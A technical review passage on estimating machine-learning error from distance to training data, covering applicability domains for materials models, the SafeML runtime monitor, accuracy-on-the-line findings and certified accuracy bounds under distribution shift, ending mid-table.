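Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, used only the inputs to calculate distance, then measured how error changed with distance. They predicted properties of materials instead of toxicity, using data on diffusion in metals, the strength of steel, the embrittlement of steel by radiation, and superconductors, plus one artificial data set.

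Their method, kernel density estimation, first rescales every input feature to the same spread. It then places a small bump on each training material, highest at the material itself and zero beyond a fixed radius. Adding up the bumps gives the density of training data at any point. The distance of a new material is

**d = 1 − (density at the new material / highest density at any training material)**

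A material in the most crowded region has a d of 0. A material with no neighbors in the training set within the radius has a d of 1, however far away it is. The scale therefore can't distinguish a slightly unfamiliar material from a completely unfamiliar one, and an envelope built on it could have only one limit for both. Adding near-copies of one common material to the training set would also raise the highest density, which would increase d for other materials whose surroundings hadn't changed.

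The researchers split the data in two ways to get test cases at many distances from the training data. Random splits produced test materials close to the training data. For more distant ones, they grouped similar materials into clusters, left out a whole cluster and trained on the rest. They sorted all the results into ten bins by d and calculated the root-mean-square error in each bin as a fraction of the standard deviation of the training values.

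A naive predictor that gives the average value for every material scores about 1 on this scale. The researchers counted a bin as inside the domain if the model scored below 1, and chose the value of d that best separated these bins from the others. This standard is undemanding because a model just inside its domain may be hardly better than the naive predictor.

They did the same for the model's error bars, which came from rescaling the disagreement within an ensemble. If error bars are accurate, the actual errors divided by the predicted ones should follow a standard normal distribution. The researchers measured how far these ratios differed from that distribution, and compared the result with that of a naive predictor that always gives the average value and the same error bar.

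Both kinds of performance generally got worse as d increased. The table gives the cut-offs for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Data | Cut-off for error | Cut-off for error bars |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Radiation embrittlement | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Steel strength | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Superconductors | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Artificial data | 1.00 | 0.65 |

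For a steel with a d of 0.75, the model's prediction is still better than the naive one, but its error bar is no better than the naive error bar. A runtime monitor that relies on the model's own error bars could therefore become unreliable before the predictions do. The cut-off also depends on the model. For steel strength, it was 0.85 for the random forest but 0.43 for a support vector regressor, although both used the same data and distance.

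The cut-offs separated good bins from bad ones perfectly in 16 of 20 combinations of data and model for error, and in 9 of 20 for error bars. These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same bins they used to score it. If error rises steadily across the bins, some cut-off will always separate them perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that choosing cut-offs this way can lead to overfitting.

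They also tested individual predictions, which need no bins. They measured performance with F1, a score that combines the share of accepted predictions that were good with the share of good predictions that were accepted. F1 was above or close to 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but in seven of the 20 the best cut-off accepted practically every prediction. Accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.75 if 60% of predictions are good, so a score of 0.7 is weak evidence. Varying the cut-off gave better evidence, with ranking predictions by d doing better than ignoring it in all 20 combinations.

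The researchers then lowered the error allowed for individual predictions on the artificial data. The first column below gives this limit as a multiple of the training values' average deviation from their mean.

| Allowed error | Cut-off in d | Accepted predictions within the allowed error | Good predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 93% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 97% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 19% | 72% |

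This is close to an envelope, with a smaller allowed error nearer the training data. However, the last row is discouraging for safety, because four in five predictions accepted at the strictest limit had too large an error. Distance could identify predictions likely to be bad, but not the extremely accurate ones.

### Where the density method fails

Schultz and colleagues deliberately broke their method in several ways. When they shuffled the property values so that the model had nothing to learn, every bin fell outside the domain. The distance d doesn't depend on the property values, so a material could have a low d and still get a useless prediction. When they used error bars without rescaling them, the error bars weren't good enough in any bin.

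A less obvious failure occurred when the data didn't form distinct clusters. The materials in a left-out cluster were then still close to the training data, so the researchers had no distant cases from which to find a boundary. Testers of any performance envelope would have the same difficulty, because they need inputs far from the training data to measure performance there.

Density estimates also get worse as the number of features grows. The F1 score was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000, and the researchers recommend 50 or fewer. They tested only tabular data, but suggest using a neural network's internal features for images or text.

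Chemical knowledge provides a separate check on the distance from the training data. For diffusion in metals, noble gases were far away, as a chemist would expect, but lanthanides were closer than expected. To ensure that 95% of accepted materials belonged to suitable chemical groups, the researchers had to lower the distance cut-off to 0.45, which excluded four in five suitable materials.

*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) builds the method into models of 33 properties, so that users get an error bar and domain guidance with each prediction. For some properties, models that use the full atomic structure would probably have been more accurate, but the researchers left them out because nobody had validated the domain method for such models.

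### One boundary or a series of limits

A single boundary suits chemical regulation because a laboratory can usually test a molecule that falls outside the domain. The main drawback is the time and money this takes. A boundary also needs less data than a curve and gives an assessor a clear rule. The OECD notes that developers can generally improve a model's measured performance by narrowing its domain, which is acceptable as long as they also report how many molecules they exclude.

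An applicability domain with a sharp boundary gives a molecule just inside it the same label as one surrounded by training data. It also excludes molecules just outside, even though their predictions may be good enough for some purposes. For example, a chemist screening thousands of candidate drugs can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in approving one.

In *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) defined 21 domains, each inside the last, which show more of how performance changes with novelty than a single domain would. They trained a solubility model 1,000 times on different parts of their data and identified the molecules it predicted badly or inconsistently. They then looked for descriptors with extreme values among those molecules and added limits on those descriptors one at a time.

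On 1,641 separate test molecules, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.04 in the widest domain to 0.90 in the narrowest, which excluded 10.6% of the molecules. Removing molecules at random did not change the error. These figures are averages over everything inside each domain, whereas an envelope must specify the error between one boundary and the next. They imply an error of about 1.8 for the molecules between the widest and narrowest boundaries, which is twice the error inside the narrowest, a much larger difference than the averages show.

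Another option is to estimate the error for each molecule. In a thesis on drug properties, Founti trained models to predict the size of the error and used them to give each compound its own prediction interval. A user can then decide whether the interval is narrow enough for their purpose without needing a general boundary.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using applicability domains from chemistry in safety engineering. A model's error rates would have to stay below set thresholds inside the domain, and the model could decline to answer outside it. This is still a single boundary, but they also suggested treating a model's operating context like the temperature of a hardware component, whose probability of failure varies with temperature. Developing that comparison would lead to a performance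 envelope, though they didn't supply a curve or any limits.

### The circularity of choosing a distance by its errors

Sushko and colleagues define a distance to model as a measure that rises as accuracy falls. If researchers try many measures and keep the one that best predicts error, the curve of error against that measure will slope upwards on their data even if the measure has little to do with novelty. Khurshid and colleagues ranked eleven measures. If eleven measures were independent and unrelated to error, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would appear to predict error at the usual 5% significance level.

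Ensemble disagreement has succeeded repeatedly on different data sets, which luck can't explain. But other measures have transferred poorly. One of the toxicity groups defined its domain by how strongly an ensemble's predictions for a new molecule correlated with those for a training molecule. When Khurshid and colleagues tried a similar measure on their data, it ranked last, with an average coverage of 5%.

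Some tools use the model's errors to define its applicability domain. In Way2Drug's *Applicability Domain*, a molecule falls outside the domain if the model predicts its three nearest training molecules worse than the training set as a whole. This is a sensible warning to a user, but it would be dangerous as a novelty measure for a performance envelope, because a common type of molecule would count as far from the training data just because the model predicts it badly. The envelope would then set a looser limit where the model is weak. A developer could get the same advantage by choosing a novelty measure after seeing the errors, even if the measure itself didn't use them.

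Choosing a measure because it predicts failure is acceptable in itself. Earthquake engineers do this when they look for an efficient measure of shaking, but they also check that it works for earthquakes of other magnitudes and distances. The developer of a chemical model could similarly choose the measure using some families of molecules, fix it, and then plot the model's error on other families. Schultz and colleagues avoid part of the problem by calculating d without using the model's errors, although they still use them to set the cut-off. For an envelope, the regulator would also have to approve the measure before the developer tests the model.

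## Estimating accuracy from distance when inputs have no labels

A chemist can usually get the right answer for an unfamiliar molecule by sending it to a laboratory. A driverless car that meets an unfamiliar road sign has to act within seconds, and nobody may ever check whether it read the sign correctly. An envelope can govern such a system in use only if a runtime monitor can measure how novel its inputs are, and if novelty predicts error without labels. Existing monitors estimate error from novelty fairly well for inputs that resemble cases engineers have already tested with labels. They are much less reliable on other inputs, and no monitor can give correct estimates for all of them.

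### How SafeML measures distance

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data and warns if the two differ too much. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. During training, SafeML stores an empirical distribution function for each feature in each class, which gives the share of training examples at or below any given value. In use, SafeML collects a batch of inputs, groups them by the class the model predicts, builds the same kind of function for each feature in each group, and measures the distance between the old and new functions.

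One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between two such functions. Suppose ten training images have brightness values of 10, 20, 30, up to 100, and five recent images have values of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 60. Then 30% of the training images and 80% of the recent ones have a brightness of 30 or less. The gap is smaller at every other value, so the distance is 0.5.

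Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between the two functions. Here it is 27, the same as the difference in average brightness. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can't exceed 1, a drawback it shares with the density measure for materials. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the functions move farther apart, so it is more suitable for an envelope with several levels.

SafeML calculates the distance for each feature separately and averages the results, so it can miss a change in how features combine. If a class contains large red signs and small blue ones in training, a batch of large blue signs and small red ones can have a distance of zero from the training data.

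When the distance is below a threshold, the system uses the model's output. When the distance is slightly above the threshold, the system can collect more inputs, and when it is well above, an operator or another fallback takes over.

### The simulator and traffic-sign tests

Farhad and colleagues tested SafeML in CARLA, a driving simulator, on models that classify drivers as safe, moderate or dangerous. The dangerous drivers went 30% over the speed limit and ignored every traffic sign. The table gives the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the training data.

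| Model | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.058 | 0.177 |

Wrong predictions were three to four times as far away as correct ones. There were fewer of them, and small groups tend to look more distant by chance, but the gap remained between groups of equal size. This is good evidence that novelty and error are correlated in the simulator. A monitor has a harder task, though, because it must estimate how many predictions in a batch are wrong without labels to separate them from the correct ones.

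The second test used a standard collection of German traffic signs. The network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study, so the researchers removed one type of sign from its training data and accuracy fell to 97.5%. With enough images, distance completely separated the wrong predictions from the right ones. But most of the mistakes were on the sign the network had never seen, so the test is much stronger evidence that distance can detect an unknown sign than that it can detect mistakes on known ones.

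### Choosing the batch size and threshold

A monitor needs a batch large enough to distinguish a real shift from chance. Farhad and colleagues choose its size by power analysis, which calculates how many inputs a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups needs about 63 inputs in each. Detecting a shift half as large takes about 250 in each.

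In the simulator, the analysis gave a batch size of at most 91 inputs. The researchers added a 30% margin and chose batches of 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second. A car at 100 km/h covers 111 metres in that time. Consecutive frames look alike, so 120 of them contain less information than the 120 independent inputs the analysis assumes.

The threshold starts at the distance between the training data and the inputs that the model misclassified in testing. It then rises in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, with correct and false alarms counted at each step. With moderate drivers, most of the distance measures had a threshold that worked well. With dangerous drivers, the balance of correct to false alarms was much worse. The test was easy, because a "bad" batch had every prediction wrong and a "good" one had at least 80% right, so a batch with half its predictions wrong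 belonged to neither group.

### From an alarm to a continuous score

A single threshold divides batches into trusted and untrusted, much as an applicability domain divides molecules. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) replaced the threshold with a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the share of wrong predictions in a batch. The maximum acceptable score for a car could then be lower near a school than on an empty road.

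To calibrate the score, they distorted traffic-sign images with artificial fog and frost and assembled batches with known proportions of right and wrong predictions. They measured each batch's distance and fitted a curve, usually a quadratic, of error against distance. An envelope could set limits directly on this batch-level curve.

They then tested the score on batches of 50 new images. The table gives their results for the Cramér–von Mises distance, which adds up squared gaps between distribution functions instead of taking the largest gap. They counted a batch as bad if more than half of its predictions were wrong.

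| Distortions in the test | Bad batches caught | Bad batches missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Motion blur and defocus | 8 | 0 | 7 |

About half of the alarms were false under unfamiliar distortions, compared with a third under familiar ones, so the curve depended partly on the kind of distortion as well as on distance. Catching all eight bad batches in the last row is encouraging but weak evidence, because eight independent successes would be consistent with a miss rate of 31%.

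The score did much better than a fixed threshold. In a comparison that counted a batch as bad if more than 40% of its predictions were wrong, the score missed 15 to 29 bad batches, depending on the distance measure, while retuned fixed thresholds missed at least 100.

### SafeML in a system-level risk model

A monitor's output affects safety only through how the rest of the system uses it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of related events. The paper simulates a platoon, in which automated vehicles follow one with a human driver. The network's inputs are the speed limit reported by a sign recogniser, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle, sensor quality and SafeML's assessment of the sign. The network gives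 a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

With normal speed and spacing, the probability of critical failure was 4%. A warning from SafeML raised it to 54%, enough to switch the vehicle to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, the system could report that it was fully safe after misreading a sign, even if the vehicle was speeding. SafeML also raised false alarms on correctly read signs and sometimes missed failures.

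The network receives only a yes-or-no flag instead of the continuous score, so the 54% was the same for every flagged sign as long as the vehicle kept to the speed limit, whether the reading was right or wrong. It therefore doesn't estimate how often the recogniser fails. To enforce an envelope, the network would need the distance itself and a measured error rate for each distance.

### A distance limit on four driving datasets

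*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) checked a distance measure against an explicit requirement. It used three networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images from mostly German cities. The system could refuse to label pixels beyond a chosen Mahalanobis distance, but it had to label at least half of the pixels and keep its risk at or below 15%. Risk here is one minus the ratio of overlap to combined area for the predicted and true regions of each class.

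The table gives the share of pixels that each network could label within the 15% limit.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new images | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

On the American images, the best network could label half of the pixels only if the permitted risk rose to 28.6%. Distance was also a poor guide to which pixels were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 to 0.89 on new Cityscapes images but only 0.61 to 0.73 on the American ones. For PSPNet, a stricter distance limit sometimes raised the risk because it discarded correct pixels and kept wrong ones.

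These are best-case results, since Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on each image separately, which a car couldn't do. Differences in camera angle and labelling conventions probably explain part of the decline. The choice of distance may also have contributed. They calculated it from the network's output scores, so a confident mistake could look like a familiar input.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

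A shift that is hard to see can still reduce accuracy a lot. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers check the labels as before. The new test sets have 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

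Every model that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on the new images than on the old ones. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could explain only about one point of this. Researchers tuning their models to the old test images over the years does not seem to explain the rest, because newer models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, and they gained more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

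This is a problem for an envelope because someone who judged novelty by how the images were collected would have put the new test set at a distance close to zero, where the allowed error is smallest.

### Accuracy on the line

The drop in accuracy was predictable. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. For the network ResNet-152, which had an old accuracy of 78.3%, this formula gives 66.7%, and the measured figure was 67.0%.

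*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found the same pattern much more widely, using more than 3,000 models. It converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the function that also turns a failure probability into a reliability index β, and plotted the results on new data against those on familiar data. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation. Lines also fitted well for satellite photographs from later years and for objects under altered lighting. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

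The accuracy drops that Recht and colleagues found are much more uniform when measured in β. Among the seven CIFAR-10 models they list in detail, accuracy fell by between 2.9 and 12.5 points, but β fell by 0.42 to 0.47. Among the eight ImageNet models, β fell by 0.31 to 0.36. If β also fell by 0.45 for a model with an error rate of one in 10,000, its errors would become about five times as frequent. Nobody has tested the pattern at such low error rates, so this is only a rough indication of what a mild shift could do to a safety-critical system.

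The line has important exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital with different staining and scanning. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that such lines can give spurious predictions when models of tabular data learn from uncurated text embeddings.

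Recent medical results are also mixed. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranks 15 blood-cell image models by accuracy before and after a change in how laboratories acquired the images. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.27 on one target collection and 0.51 on the others, where 1 means identical rankings.

An envelope describes how one model performs across many distances. Even a perfect line does not show this, because it relates many models under one shift. Drawing the line also requires labelled data from the new setting.

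### Estimates from confidence, agreement and distance

Several methods are meant to estimate accuracy without labels. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups them by the evidence they use.

Confidence methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence scores. In average thresholded confidence, engineers choose a threshold so that the share of familiar inputs scoring below it equals the known error rate. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 familiar images wrong, they might set the threshold at 0.62 because 100 of those images score below it. If 250 of 1,000 new images score below 0.62, the estimated error is 25%. The method fails if the model is confidently wrong, which often happens when it has learned a shortcut that works for most of the training data but not for a minority group.

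Agreement methods compare the predictions of two or more models. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows nearly the same line, so engineers can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate the line for accuracy. Yu and colleagues report that this method outperformed average threshold confidence in experiments, but neither line holds under every shift.

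Distance methods come closest to a performance envelope. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which engineers measure the shift between the training data and several labelled test sets, measure the model's accuracy on each set, and fit a function that predicts accuracy from the shift. The paper extends this approach to models that were not used to fit the function. One common measure of shift, the Fréchet distance, combines the difference between two data sets' average features with the difference in how their features vary.

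The accuracy of these estimates depends heavily on the data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports average estimation errors under natural shifts ranging from about 4 percentage points to more than 35 in tests that used only the two rarest classes. Even 4 points is forty times the total error that the worked example at the start allows for near inputs.

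Choosing between models is easier than estimating their error. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models at new hospitals and reports a correlation with their true ranking of up to 0.943, which means only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. But such rankings can be fragile. In the blood-cell study, a signal based on the variety of a model's predictions worked almost perfectly when every cell type was equally common. With a realistic mix, a good model should mostly predict the common types, so the signal did worse than choosing the model with the best accuracy on familiar data.

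Some newer methods use better evidence. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's raw output scores, which contain information lost when they are converted to probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a separate, broadly trained model, on the grounds that a model's own outputs become less trustworthy as the shift grows.

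### Why unlabelled inputs cannot settle the error rate

Better evidence from inputs alone cannot fully determine a model's accuracy. Suppose a monitor tracks a car's model as it classifies 100 road signs. Eighty are familiar, and the model classifies them correctly. The other 20 all show the same sign, which is missing from the training data, and the model classifies it as "no entry". With the same inputs, the error rate is 0% in a country where the sign means "no entry" and 20% in a country where it means something else.

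The images, training data and model are identical in both countries, so every distance, confidence score and rate of agreement is identical too, and so is any estimate based on them. An estimate of 10% is wrong by 10 points in both countries, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them.

If a country changed the meaning of a familiar sign, the error rate would rise while the sign's distance from the training data stayed at zero. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this a concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change.

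An estimate without labels therefore needs an assumption about how the new setting differs from the old one. The main options are below.

| Assumption | How engineers estimate the error | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers stay the same, and labelled data covers the new inputs | Reweight the labelled results to match the new mix of inputs | A sign changes meaning, or is missing from the labelled data |
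| Only the mix of classes changes | Reweight the error rate of each class | Images within a class change too |
| The model's confidence stays accurate | Subtract average confidence from 100% | The model is confidently wrong |
| The new shift resembles earlier ones with labels | Read the error off a fitted curve or line | The shift is of a new kind |

Suppose the first assumption holds and a model errs on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night-time images. If night-time images rise from a tenth to half of all inputs, the error rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5%. Engineers can calculate this increase without new labels. Real shifts can have several causes, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that modelling only one can give an inaccurate estimate.

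An envelope relies mostly on the last assumption. Testers measure the error at each distance with labelled data, and the monitor's estimates then depend on new inputs behaving like tested ones at the same distance. This works only if the distance is a sufficient measure in the earthquake engineers' sense, and the results for unfamiliar distortions and American streets suggest that current distances often aren't.

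A few labels can correct much of the error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model's predictions as stand-in labels for a large set of inputs, then corrects the bias with a few true labels. For example, suppose the stand-ins give an error rate of 2% overall. If they give 3% on a labelled sample whose true rate is 5%, the method adds the 2-point difference to the overall rate, and the corrected estimate is 4%.

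Labeling a small sample suits an envelope's loose limits particularly well. In the earlier worked example, 29 far inputs without a mistake were enough to support the 10% limit, so a manufacturer could have people label a few dozen recorded far inputs each month. The labels would arrive too late to prevent mistakes on those inputs, but the manufacturer could use them to detect when the curve no longer held.

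### Distance in high dimensions

Another objection is that distance from the training data means little for images, because nearly every new image lies outside the range of the training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, each with 3,072 independent pixel values, as in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A new image from the same distribution has a 99.8% chance of being within the training range on any one value, but only about a 0.2% chance of being within it on all 3,072. The chance is even smaller if the range is defined more strictly, as the set of all weighted averages of the training images.

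Distances also become less informative. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the distance between two random images varies by only about 1.3% around its average, so most pairs of images are about equally far apart. Henriksson and colleagues list this among the reasons that unusual images are hard to detect.

The usual reply is that pixels are far from independent and that a network's learned features matter more than raw pixels. Farhad and colleagues reduced 100 features from the last layer of their traffic-sign network to 11 combinations that kept 85% of the variation. The combinations separated distorted images from clean ones much better than pixels did. With 11 independent values instead of 3,072, the chance that an input is within range on all of them is about 98%, and the distance between random pairs varies by about 22%.

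The reply is largely convincing. Networks are accurate on held-out images even though nearly all of those images are outside the pixel range, so being outside that range can't be what causes errors. But learned features bring back an earlier difficulty, because a network that never learned to tell dogs from cats has no feature that would make a dog look novel. The features also change when engineers retrain the network, so the same image can have a different distance in the next version, and each version would need a new performance curve.

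### What novelty detection can support in a safety argument

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, reviewed how novelty detection can contribute to one. Before training, a detector can help engineers find gaps in their data. During testing, it can locate regions where the model is weak, and the detector's accuracy can be one of the conditions for release. In use, it can trigger a fallback, call an operator, or signal that conditions have changed and the safety case needs revising.

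They recommend measurable requirements for the detector itself, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection. Whether a detector that meets these requirements is useful depends heavily on the exposure distribution. Suppose far inputs make up 0.1% of use, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises false alarms on 5% of other inputs. In 100,000 inputs, it would catch 95 far ones, miss five and raise 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real, and operators would soon stop trusting the detector.

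Hodge and colleagues also warn that novel inputs are not necessarily unsafe. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a general novelty detector may stop it there. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that shifts in the inputs may not affect overall performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models instead of distance to avoid such false alarms. Its method provably ignores harmless shifts and detects harmful ones, but only under assumptions about how the distribution changes.

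A familiar input can also be unsafe. Distance can flag a foreign road sign or a rare local one, but not a common sign that the network failed to learn, so an envelope still needs ordinary testing at a distance of zero.

The hardest inputs to detect are those that differ only slightly from the training data but have a different meaning. Detection speed is another obstacle. Few of the studies in the York review report how long detection takes, and fewer still give a worst case. Hodge and colleagues also list the unsolved problem of estimating how often a system will leave its design conditions, how far outside them it will go, and how well it will perform there.

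## Mathematical guarantees on accuracy under a bounded shift

A fitted curve of error against distance is reliable only if the system's error on new inputs is similar to its error on tested inputs at the same distance. Some researchers avoid this assumption by proving a limit on the error for every shift up to a given size. Such a limit could serve as the upper bound U(d) in a performance envelope, where d measures the shift in a whole population of inputs. So far the useful guarantees cover only narrow changes, such as a colour cast, and the limits from general guarantees are too high to show that a system meets the error rates safety standards require.

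### Wasserstein distance

SafeML calculates the Wasserstein distance for one feature at a time, but the definition extends to whole inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two collections of images is the smallest average change per image that turns one collection into the other. The distance is at most 0.5 if one image in ten changes by 5 units and the rest stay the same, or if every image changes by 0.5 units.

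The units depend on how researchers measure the change in a single image. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) measure colour changes in doublings. Doubling the red in an image is a change of 1, and doubling the red while halving the green is a change of √2, or about 1.4. After changing the colours, they rescale the image so that its brightest value is 1.

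### How added noise makes a guarantee possible

Kumar and colleagues proved that, for every shift with a Wasserstein distance of at most ε,

**accuracy after the shift ≥ original accuracy − ψ(ε)**

The guarantee holds for any model, but the system must randomly alter each input before the model receives it. Both accuracies are for the system with this noise. To protect against colour shifts, for example, the system multiplies the red, green and blue values in each image by random factors.

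The proof pairs each original image with its shifted version, which must have the same correct label. Noise turns each image into a cloud of possible images, and the two clouds overlap. Within the overlap, the model receives the same image with the same label in both cases, so its accuracy is the same. Only the part outside the overlap can reduce accuracy, and the size of that part is at most ψ of the distance between the two images. The proof then averages over all pairs. Because ψ flattens out as distance grows, the average loss can't exceed ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

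If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. The table gives the largest possible loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for two amounts of noise.

| Average colour shift (ε) | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 38 | 4 |
| 2 | 68 | 8 |
| 4 | 95 | 16 |

More noise gives a flatter curve but leaves the model with less information, so the original accuracy tends to be lower. When σ is 10, one standard deviation of noise multiplies or divides a colour by about 1,000, and one colour is usually much stronger than the other two.

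### The certified curves

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110. For brightness and saturation shifts they used uniform noise over a range of width a, which makes ψ(ε) equal to ε/a until it reaches 1, so the certified accuracy falls linearly with ε over that range. With a = 12, one of their settings, each unit of shift lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points.

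Two of the curves are flat. For one, the system rotates all the hues in an image by a random angle from the full colour circle. An image and a hue-shifted version of it then produce the same cloud, so ψ is zero and the certified accuracy is 87.9% for a hue shift of any size. For the other, the system keeps one of the three colour channels at random and blanks the rest, which gives a certified accuracy of 87.1% for any colour shift. The guarantee holds because the system discards the information that the shift would change. This works well for recognizing frogs and lorries, but it would work poorly for reading traffic lights, where the system needs that colour information.

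These guarantees are strong enough to be useful on this task. Certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network on randomly shifted images. For small shifts, it was also close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with noise. Calculating a certificate at 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

The guarantee also covers deliberate attacks, as long as the average change stays within ε. An attacker can leave the most robust images alone and concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Under such an attack, an undefended network's accuracy fell far below the protected network's certified accuracy.

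The colour certificate covers only changes in colour. If no colour change can turn one image into another, the distance between them is infinite, so the guarantee doesn't apply to new objects or unfamiliar streets. Kumar and colleagues list weather among the harder cases for future research.

The other limitation is the size of the accuracy losses that the certificate allows for. The worked example at the start allows an error rate of 0.001 for near inputs. Even if the original error were zero and σ were 10, the certificate would guarantee an error rate that low only for average colour shifts up to 0.025, less than a 2% change in one colour.

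### Limiting how fast a model's output can change

Another approach uses the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input. Kumar and colleagues avoided this constant because it becomes extremely large for deep networks. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose calculating an upper limit on the constant with software for verifying neural networks. Under their theorem, the average loss after a shift of size ρ is at most the original average loss plus ρ times a constant that depends on the model and its scoring rule.

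The theorem is wrong as stated. Consider a model that answers "cat" to every photograph. Its output never changes, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, and the theorem implies that its error can't rise. But if the share of photographs showing cats falls from 90% to 10%, its error rises from 10% to 90%. The proof wrongly assumes that the labels at two different inputs have the same distribution. A correct version would also need a limit on how quickly the right answers change as the input changes. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing only images with the same label.

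### The Hellinger bound for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, found a bound that requires no added noise and no knowledge of the model's internals. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares how common each kind of input is before and after a shift. If the shares are pᵢ before and qᵢ after, the distance is

**ρ = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))**

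It is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the two distributions have no inputs in common. A rise in night-time images from 10% to 20% is a distance of 0.1. If e is the original error rate, then after any shift up to ρ

**error ≤ e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)·e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)**

as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √e. The table gives the resulting limits for three models.

| Hellinger distance | Original error 0.01% | Original error 1% | Original error 10% |
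|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65% | 2.9% | 15% |
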